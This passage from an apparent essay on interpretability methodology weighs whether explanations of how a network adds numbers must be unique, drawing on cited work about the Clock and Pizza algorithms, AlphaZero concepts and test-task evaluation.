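Someone who asks how a network adds two numbers may not feel that a list of maps, tolerances and failed rival explanations answers the question. Méloux and colleagues attribute the expectation of a single explanation partly to people's preference for one coherent account and a definite conclusion. Lin and Liu also consider the objection that interpretability is engineering and doesn't need the formalities of causal science. They reply that their rules apply only to researchers who make causal claims. This exempts engineers who make no such claims, but it doesn't give the person who asked the question an explanation.

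A better reply is that people can check predictions and edits without settling on one algorithm. Joshi and colleagues cite work in which concepts taken from the chess program AlphaZero helped grandmasters improve. The improvement is real whether or not those concepts are the only correct description of the program.

However, success in tested cases may not carry over to new ones. Joshi and colleagues list edits to a model that stop working when someone rephrases the prompt, and probes that fail on a different kind of data. They cite these failures against a 2025 proposal by Neel Nanda and others to judge interpretability by results on well-chosen test tasks. They argue that success on a test task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed there but fail at the real goal.

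This requirement is much weaker than uniqueness, because many rival accounts serve the goal equally well. The Clock and the Pizza both predict that removing all of a network's main frequencies will make it fail, so someone who plans to do that doesn't need to choose between them. The choice matters when copying one frequency cluster's activations from one sum into another, because the two accounts can then predict different answers.
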